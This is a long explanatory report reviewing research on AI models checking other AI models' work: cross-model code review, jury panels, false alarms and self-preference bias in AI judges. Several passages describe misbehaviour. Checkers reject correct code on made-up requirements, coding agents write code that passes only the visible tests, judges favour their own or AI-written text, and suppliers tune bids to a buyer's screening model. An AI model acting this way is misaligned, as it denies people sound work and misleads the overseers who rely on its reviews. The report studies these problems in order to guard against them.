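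The lightweight checker's results suggest that a checker's ability matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from a different developer than Opus, but it found only 20% to 24% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for Opus in a fresh session. Its F1 score was also lower, though not significantly. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to Opus and GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

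The type of work may matter as well. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer scored higher than all four in which Opus reviewed its own work. On code, a fresh review by Opus scored highest, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, which found slightly more of the planted errors but raised more false alarms. Each comparison rests on ten pieces of work, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

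Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these made up 9% of their false alarms, and most flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A buyer whose checker is older than the supplier's model can expect more of these errors.

Song also tried the reviewers on 12 news articles in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had documented 43 errors. Three GPT-5.4 reviews together found 77% of the errors, three Opus reviews found 56%, and all six found 86%. These errors were real rather than planted, so the result is more relevant to a buyer of reports. However, only about one finding in seven matched a known error, so somebody would have had to sort through many other findings.

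### How far to trust these figures

The study has a single author and serious gaps in its records. Song excluded 14 failed sessions, and also excluded a run of 30 self-reviews because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. No raw model output survives for the other sessions in which Opus reviewed its own work.

A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its results by hand. It could count a finding as correct based on the line number alone. It also searched the findings for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found.

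The headline figures are also at the high end of the range across runs. Opus found 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best pair of Opus reviews. But when Song repeated the comparison on a public dataset of errors by older models, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more than two same-model reviews, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

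Together with the work of Lu and colleagues, this makes it fairly likely that a buyer benefits from checking with a model other than the producer's own. There is much less evidence that a different but weaker model is worth using.

### Adding more checkers

If a second model helps, a buyer might consider a panel of several. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses a formula for the probability that every member of a panel is wrong. Applied to checkers that each miss a share q of defects, with a correlation r between any two, it becomes:

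P(all M miss) = q × (qk + 1)/(k + 1) × … × (qk + M − 1)/(k + M − 1), where k = 1/r − 1

Each factor is the probability that the next checker misses a defect that all the earlier ones missed. For two checkers, the formula gives the same result as q² + r·q(1−q). With 50 defects, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the results are:

| Checkers | Chance that the last one misses what the others missed | Defects missed by all | The same if misses were independent |
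|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 73% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.5 | 0.08 |

The fourth checker finds only about one more defect. Even this may be an overestimate, because the formula attributes all the correlation to some defects being harder for every checker. Chen's results suggest that large groups of models fail together more often than pairwise correlations imply.

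Across five benchmarks, Liu also found that errors had a mean correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between different models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. If checkers' misses were correlated to the same degree, two runs of one model would both miss 7.4 of the 50 defects, two different models of one family 6.2, and two models of different families 5.8. Most of the benefit would come from using a different model, and little from choosing one from another family.

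### Juries against the best single model

In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each of 674 olympiad problems, and three models from other developers served as jurors. Each juror solved the problem on its own, without reading the work it was judging, and the jury picked the candidate answer that matched the most jurors' answers. The jury picked a right answer 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for taking the most common of the twelve answers and 62.2% for letting Qwen score its own candidates. At least one of the twelve was right for 79.1% of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could have done better.

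Some of this improvement may come from the jurors' ability. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, averaging over the same four models so that ability was equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on one set of 30 competition problems, but had almost no advantage on another such set or on graduate science questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found less benefit. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that carry as much information as n correlated ones is approximately

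n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which gives 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. However many judges the panel has, this number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided human annotators. But the judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

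Liu's and Kohli's results are compatible because they compare panels with different alternatives. Liu mostly compares a panel with repeated votes from one model, while Kohli compares a panel with its best member. Liu also acknowledges that a panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

A more varied panel still has this difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on their main dataset. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the panel of all eleven models scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%.

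A buyer who can test several checkers on work with known defects may do best to pick the strongest and use it alone. Without such a test, using a panel of several checkers offers some protection against relying on a bad one.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A panel can also help a buyer decide which items a person should look at. In Liu's tests, four models gave the same answer to 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and 99.5% of those answers were right. For code, Liu ran the four models' programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The chosen program passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all four outputs matched and 52.9% of the time when they didn't, though there were only 17 problems where they didn't match.

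Agreement was less reliable in science. On graduate-level questions, the four models were unanimous only 13% of the time, and six of those unanimous answers (23%) were marked wrong. Liu found that two of the six were grading mistakes. In each of the other four, the models had all made the same assumption. In one, they gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A buyer could prevent that kind of mistake by stating the units in the order, but agreement among checkers would not reveal it.

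This method requires the buyer's models to do the work again, which takes little compute for a calculation but could take a lot for a large program. Liu reduced the compute needed by running two models first and adding the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of 4.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a method that needs less computation. They gave the producer's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the words were under that model, to catch confident errors that the producer's own uncertainty doesn't reveal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the producer's uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion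 parameters, which is small, and the answers were short. The method also needs access to the second model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for text that a customer supplies.

Having the second model answer the question itself, and flagging any difference, worked at least as well as using surprise on every benchmark. On school mathematics problems, this method's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for surprise. Asking the second model whether the answer was right, without letting it reason first, was little better than guessing on the knowledge questions. A buyer checking work with short, definite answers may therefore do better to have its checker work out the answer before it sees the supplier's.

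On MMLU, the second model didn't have to be more capable than the producer, and some of the best results came from pairs of equal-sized models from different families. On trivia questions with a passage to read, a stronger second model detected more errors. The method failed when the two models had similar weaknesses. For one pair on the trivia questions, a Mistral model and a Qwen model with almost equal accuracy, the AUROC was 0.42, meaning wrong answers tended to be less surprising to the second model than right ones.

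## Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

Only Claude produced the work in Song's experiment, so the results couldn't separate the effect of using a different model as checker from the effect of using a better one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, each write programs and review both its own and the other's.

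The 116 tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The checker received the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to output a complete program, either the draft or a corrected version, which was tested against the hidden tests. In the table, a *fix* is a task where the draft failed and the reviewed program passed, and a *regression* is the reverse.

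| Producer | Checker | Tasks passed | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude and Codex both improved Codex's drafts when checking them, but Codex made Claude's drafts worse. All three changes were statistically significant, though the last only just. There was no statistically significant difference between the two mixed pairs, in which one model checked the other's drafts.

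Claude was the better checker whichever model had written the draft. When Claude checked instead of Codex, 6 more of Codex's programs passed and 10 more of Claude's own. If the main benefit came from having a different model check the work, Claude's advantage should have been larger on Codex's drafts. There were too few tasks to be sure, but this suggests that the checker's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer.

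Letting Claude write the program without a review was the cheapest way to get the highest pass rate. The checker had to output a whole program, so Claude may have solved the problem from scratch in some of its 26 fixes. At least one fix only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

### When a check makes good work worse

Let a be the share of drafts that pass, f the share of failing drafts that the checker fixes, and b the share of passing drafts that it breaks. After the review, the pass rate is

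a + (1 − a)f − ab

so the review helps only if (1 − a)f > ab. Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failing drafts (f = 0.64) and broke 6 of its 83 passing ones (b = 0.07). A checker with those rates would help a producer that is right less than about 90% of the time and harm a better one.

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 of the 10 failing ones and broke 13 of the 106 passing ones. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the mistakes a reader could find, since Claude spent 86 seconds on a task, compared with 39 for Codex. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. In the examples the researchers read, helpful reviews tended to fix one detail and keep the rest, but the researchers didn't count how often this happened.

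A buyer's checker usually accepts or rejects work rather than rewriting it, so the closest equivalent of a regression is a false alarm, which sends sound work back to the supplier. But the regression counts don't give a false-alarm rate. If a checker wrongly thought a program was faulty but rewrote it correctly, the experiment didn't record the false alarm. And a checker that must output a program may change code it would otherwise have accepted. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the checker to decide first whether to intervene.

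Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the recommendation to use Claude to review Codex is dated. But the condition for a review to help doesn't depend on which models are used.

### Rejecting code that meets the requirement

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms directly. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each program met its task description, without being able to run the code. The models had to answer only yes or no under the shortest prompt, add an explanation under a longer one, and also provide a corrected program under the longest if they answered no.

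On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain its decision, and 73.2% when it also had to offer a fix. Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest raised false rejections from 43 to 120 and cut false acceptances from 4 to 0.

For most buyers, the longest prompt is a worse choice than the shortest. In the retailer's delivery of 1,000 items, 50 of them defective, the shortest prompt would catch about 49 of the defects at these rates and raise about 249 false alarms. The longest would catch all 50 but raise about 695 false alarms.

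GPT-4o was an extreme case, but all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on all three benchmarks. For Claude on HumanEval, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. Asking for a fix may lead a model to find something to fix, and the checkers in the Claude and Codex experiment were also asked for fixes.

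Jin and Chen also sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input that would trigger it. Another 14% relied on a requirement missing from the description, and 12% on a misreading of a stated requirement. Complaints about style were rare. If a buyer forwards such objections, the supplier has to answer each one, and it can fairly refuse to meet a requirement that wasn't part of the order.

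When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations named the right type of bug between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. So a supplier who followed the explanation might fix the wrong thing.

The five models are old and the tasks are simple, so current checkers may raise far fewer false alarms. Some of the "correct" programs may also follow only one of several reasonable readings of the description. A buyer can find out how often its own checker raises false alarms by running it, with the exact prompt it plans to use, on past deliveries that turned out to be sound.

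### What running the code adds

Jin and Chen then added a filter that runs the code. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on a set of tests. If the original passes, and the fix either behaves identically or fails, the filter overturns the rejection. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another benchmark, MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly, because some buggy programs pass a limited set of tests. These results overstate how well the method would work for a buyer, because the filter used the benchmarks' own tests as well as some that GPT-4o wrote. A buyer rarely has ready-made tests that cover the whole order.

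One option is to have an AI write small checks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had a model write short Python functions that each answer one yes-or-no question about a piece of work. The model then revised them over 20 rounds, using examples of correct and incorrect work that the functions had misjudged. The final sets contained one to six functions.

The method was tested on solutions GPT-4.1 wrote to LiveCodeBench problems. With GPT-5.4 writing the checks, the F1 score for telling right solutions from wrong ones rose from 47.4% to 79.6% over the revisions. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the score didn't improve. These scores are optimistic because they come from the same examples that guided the revisions, but the GPT-5.4 checks scored almost as well (78.7%) on another model's solutions to the same problems.

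The functions weren't allowed to run the submitted program. The best set checked that the program could be parsed as Python and had the form the task required, and it used the results of sample tests when these were available. It also searched for comments such as "maybe" and "that's too slow", which suggest the producer had doubts. The first version had no test results, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka didn't measure how much of the improvement came from adding them.

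Some of these checks are easier for a supplier to game than others. A supplier can delete a doubtful comment with no effort and without changing the program, but to pass a test, the program must behave correctly on at least that input. Coding agents sometimes write code that works only on the visible tests, so a buyer has reason to keep some tests secret.

Such checks can also help the producer. When GPT-4.1 could call the best set of checks while solving the LiveCodeBench problems, its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 42.9%. This gain is small for a supplier that could use a newer model instead.

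### Bugs from real projects

Unlike contest problems, most commercial software doesn't fit in one file. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on past bugs from real projects. Its 1,000 public tasks come from 98 open-source projects. Each task is a *pull request*, a proposed change that maintainers can merge into the code or turn down, and each contains a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards.

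Claude Opus 5 did best, naming the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of tasks, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer whose supplier has already reviewed the code.

GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the earlier experiment, found about 56% of the bugs, which places it between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 (58%), the versions before and after the Claude model in that experiment. So GPT-5.5 was probably not much worse than Claude at reviewing when it only had to list problems. Its poor record on Claude's drafts may be due in large part to being told to output a new program.

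The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private code repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The private code can't have been in the models' training data, but some of the public code may well have been. A buyer of custom software should expect results closer to those on the private code.

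The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Running code was sometimes decisive. In one task, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test project to prove that a file was missing from the finished product.

The agents also relied on what the code's author said about it. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described its intended behaviour in both a code comment and the description of the change. This is a particular danger when the author is a supplier, whose AI also writes the comments and the description. A buyer could remove both before the check, or tell the checker to treat them as claims to test.

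Combining different models helped little. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs. Three passes by that model found 61% and three passes by different models found 60%, each at about three and a half times the cost. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a fuller list of findings raised its share to 63% at no extra cost, but the same request made no difference for Opus 5. Song's mixed pairs did better, but they were tested on planted errors, and no further model decided which findings to keep.

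Yang and colleagues didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, but they checked only for the one known bug, so the other comments could be valuable or worthless. Their estimate that a human and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs also calls for caution, because the human contribution to that figure comes from building the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The estimate also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

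Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file were harder to review. A buyer who receives a whole program at once has the hardest review to do, and the same checker might work better if the buyer asked for delivery in parts.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Field studies give very different figures for how often developers follow an AI reviewer's advice:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
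|---|---|---|
| Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | Comments whose discussion someone marked as resolved | 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor, 54.8% for Codex |
| Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Suggested code that ended up in the merged program | 16.6% for AI, 56.5% for humans |

The studies cover different projects, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the new code was closer to it than to the original code and the project had merged the new code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker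 Beko where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but that figure is weak evidence of how many bugs they fixed.

An unresolved comment isn't necessarily a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, in 112 the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the AI was wrong. The explanations about purpose matter most for a buyer, because the buyer's checker usually doesn't know why the supplier made each choice. These discussions may be unrepresentative, since only 7% of the unresolved comments had received any reply.

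It is also unclear how much AI comments help a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

### Agents that review their own code

Reviews that pair different AI models seem to be rare in open-source projects. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, and an AI reviewed AI-written code in only 928. In 94% of those, the agent reviewed its own code.

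The practice also appears to be common inside companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), a VentureBeat article, reports on a survey by the publisher LeadDev in which 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in making self-review look like a problem.

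Self-review usually comes on top of human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But the human review can be superficial, as 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most suppliers probably couldn't tell a buyer how well their own checks work.

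### AI-written code from outside contributors

Open-source maintainers are somewhat like buyers. They receive code from people they may not know, can't see how it was made, and have to maintain it afterwards. They usually spend time on it rather than money.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some of the 61% without leaving a comment.

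Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues. They used earlier trends to predict what would have happened in 2025 without the spread of AI coding tools. The number of pull requests was higher than predicted, and the share that maintainers merged was lower. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the prediction. Other changes in 2025 could have contributed, but maintainers also describe a flood of plausible, low-quality submissions.

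The case closest to a purchase is cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, which paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty as AI-written reports increased. The project ended the scheme in January 2026. Senders lost almost nothing by submitting a bad report, so this was close to the case where F = 0, and bad reports kept arriving even though the maintainers rejected nearly all submissions.

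It is harder to tell whether the AI-written code that maintainers accept is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards, and another study in which a third of rejected agent pull requests showed no visible reason for the rejection. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about how often maintainers accept such code and how much work it takes to review, depending on which agents and projects they included.

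Maintainers have responded by asking for more evidence before they start reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most didn't reject code just because an AI had written it. They wanted a limited change with a stated reason, evidence of testing beyond the project's automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. The paper also cites a count of AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of the 118 projects that had one, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

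## AI judges that prefer AI-written offers and applications

An AI that chooses between bids or job applications can favour one because it reads as if an AI wrote it. Every statement in the favoured text may be true, so this problem differs from a judge overrating a weaker model because the two make the same mistakes.

### Choosing between descriptions of the same thing

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, wrote their own descriptions. The models then had to choose which of two products, papers or films to recommend. Both options were the same item, one with the human description and one with an AI description.

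For the products, the writing models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For the papers, they received the full text without the abstract, along with a length limit. For the films, they received only the title and year.

The models might prefer AI text simply because it is better. To test this, the researchers had 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, choose between human texts and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 texts without knowing which were which.

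| AI writer | Item | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people and models is largest for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference. The film texts may differ in content too, since the models wrote them from memory. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary because it was small.

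The order of the two texts also mattered. GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 picked the first product just as often. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which keeps this bias from favouring either writer but can hide a real preference. For example, a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, will choose AI text only 58% of the time overall.

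*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the runs that recorded position and found that, in the median run, order alone decided 40% of the items. A buyer who compares bids with AI should therefore run each comparison in both orders and treat the bids as tied if the verdict changes.

### Résumés rewritten by the model that judges them

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary about as long as a typical human one. Each model then compared its own summary with either the human one or another model's for the same candidate, and chose the stronger.

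The researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They ran a regression that adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people each compare 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them.

After the regression adjustment, the five larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries over human ones. Each figure is the probability that the model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The three models that the researchers compared with human judgements also tended to choose their own summaries when people had preferred the human ones.

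The results were much weaker between models. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12 points. Llama showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used the human judgements to control for quality, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model.

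Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered two résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the evaluator, and the evaluator picked four of the ten. On average, the résumés with the evaluator's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

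This simulation doesn't show that an applicant gains by using the same model as the employer, because it included no summaries written by other models. It also held the candidates' qualifications constant but not the quality of the writing, so part of the advantage may come from clearer summaries.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

One explanation is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. This explanation comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by the other models and by people 73.5% of the time.

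Quality alone couldn't explain the preferences. When any two of these models compared each other's summaries with their own, their average preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if both judged quality correctly.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred them, though Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In one of the two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels saying who had written each summary. The labels had no clear effect in the other collection or on Llama 2.

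Later work attributes much of the apparent self-preference to uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong will often misjudge the answers to it, including its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. For each question on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they compared how strongly the judge favoured that answer with how strongly it favoured an equally poor answer from another model.

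In a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% probability of being better than the correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers about 29%, leaving only 6.5 points as self-preference. Across all the experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias was larger in some bigger models. On one set of open-ended questions, it rose from about zero in the smallest Qwen 2.5 models to 11.9 points in the largest tested.

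Another explanation is that models favour text that seems familiar, whoever wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four model families rated the same family's answers. Judges from that family favoured them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Accounting for the probability each judge assigned to the wording reduced this effect by 61%. This suggests that much of the preference is associated with predictable wording, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes it.

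Żatuchin reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data to test whether models preferred their own writing or AI writing in general. In the product experiment, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three experiments, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points and not statistically significant. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in this question, but the original data are public.

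Self-recognition therefore probably isn't the main reason for the preference in that experiment. The five models all seem to prefer AI writing, and a buyer wouldn't remove that bias by choosing a checker from a different model family.

### Tests on newer models

The models that Laurito and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones show a similar preference. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected four one-page research proposals for each of eight projects, one written by a researcher and one by each of three AI models from 2025. Four human reviewers gave the human and AI proposals almost the same average score, 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave the human proposals about 3.5 and the AI ones about 4.4.

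Neither reviewer clearly favoured its own developer. Both ranked ChatGPT's proposals highest and Claude's lowest among those from the three AI writers. The scoring rubric gave points for detailed tool lists, timelines and risk plans, which the AI proposals often included in a generic form. The AI reviewers may have given more credit for these than people did. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only eight projects.

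In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which AI models wrote every application. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate and a job, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Letters by the most favoured model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average when evaluators were given only the letter, and 0.12 above when they were also given the CV.

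With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters most, by 0.22 points. But the average evaluator also favoured them by 0.10, so little more than half of that preference was specific to DeepSeek. GPT-5-mini's extra preference for its own letters was smaller, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own letters almost exactly average.

Even small differences in score can change who gets an interview. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small Llama model and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this difference in models lost 1.8 of the stronger candidates their interviews, in addition to the roughly two who lost theirs even when everyone used the same model.

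Measurable features of the text, most importantly its similarity to the job advertisement, explained almost all of the differences between writers. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a letter that addresses the advertised job more closely can be better.

Several tests found little or no self-preference:

- *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 didn't rate their own company's code more favourably.
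- *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that four mid-tier models accepted correct changes to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written them. The study could not rule out effects below about 13 percentage points.
- According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. The older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

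Current models can nevertheless recognise AI writing very well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It did much worse with texts by other developers' models, and named the exact model for only 6% of all texts. A buyer could use this ability to guess which developer's model a supplier used for a report, and then choose a checker from another developer.

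### What a supplier gains by matching the buyer's model

A supplier that learns which model screens its bids can use that model to write them. This is gaming if it raises a bid's score without improving the offer, but the supplier doesn't have to hide a defect or make a false statement. A contract that fines defects wouldn't deter it.

How much a supplier gains by using the same model as the buyer depends on what competitors do. Against bids written by people, using any AI model could bring a large advantage. Against other AI-written bids, the benefit of matching the buyer's model is smaller and may be negative. If the 12-point preference that Xu and colleagues found for DeepSeek-V3 carried over to bids, and the buyer used that model, a supplier also using it would win about 56 of 100 otherwise equal contests against one using GPT-4o. But if the buyer used GPT-4o, the supplier using GPT-4o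 would tend to lose to the one using DeepSeek-V3.

A better strategy for the supplier is to write several versions with different models and submit the one that the buyer's model scores highest. Pagan and colleagues consider the risk of this modest, because models' preferences change with each update. However, a supplier with access to the buyer's model can easily repeat the test after every update. Keeping the model and the scoring prompt secret would make this harder.

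### Reducing the preference

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce models' preference for their own summaries over human ones. Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote among the evaluator and two small Llama models cut it to between 23% and 30% for all three evaluators.

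The second remedy may work partly by adding noise. If the two extra voters flipped coins, they would halve the bias, taking GPT-4o's from 82% to 41%, but they would also halve the evaluator's advantage over chance in picking the better candidate. A buyer considering such a panel should therefore check that it still identifies the stronger bid.

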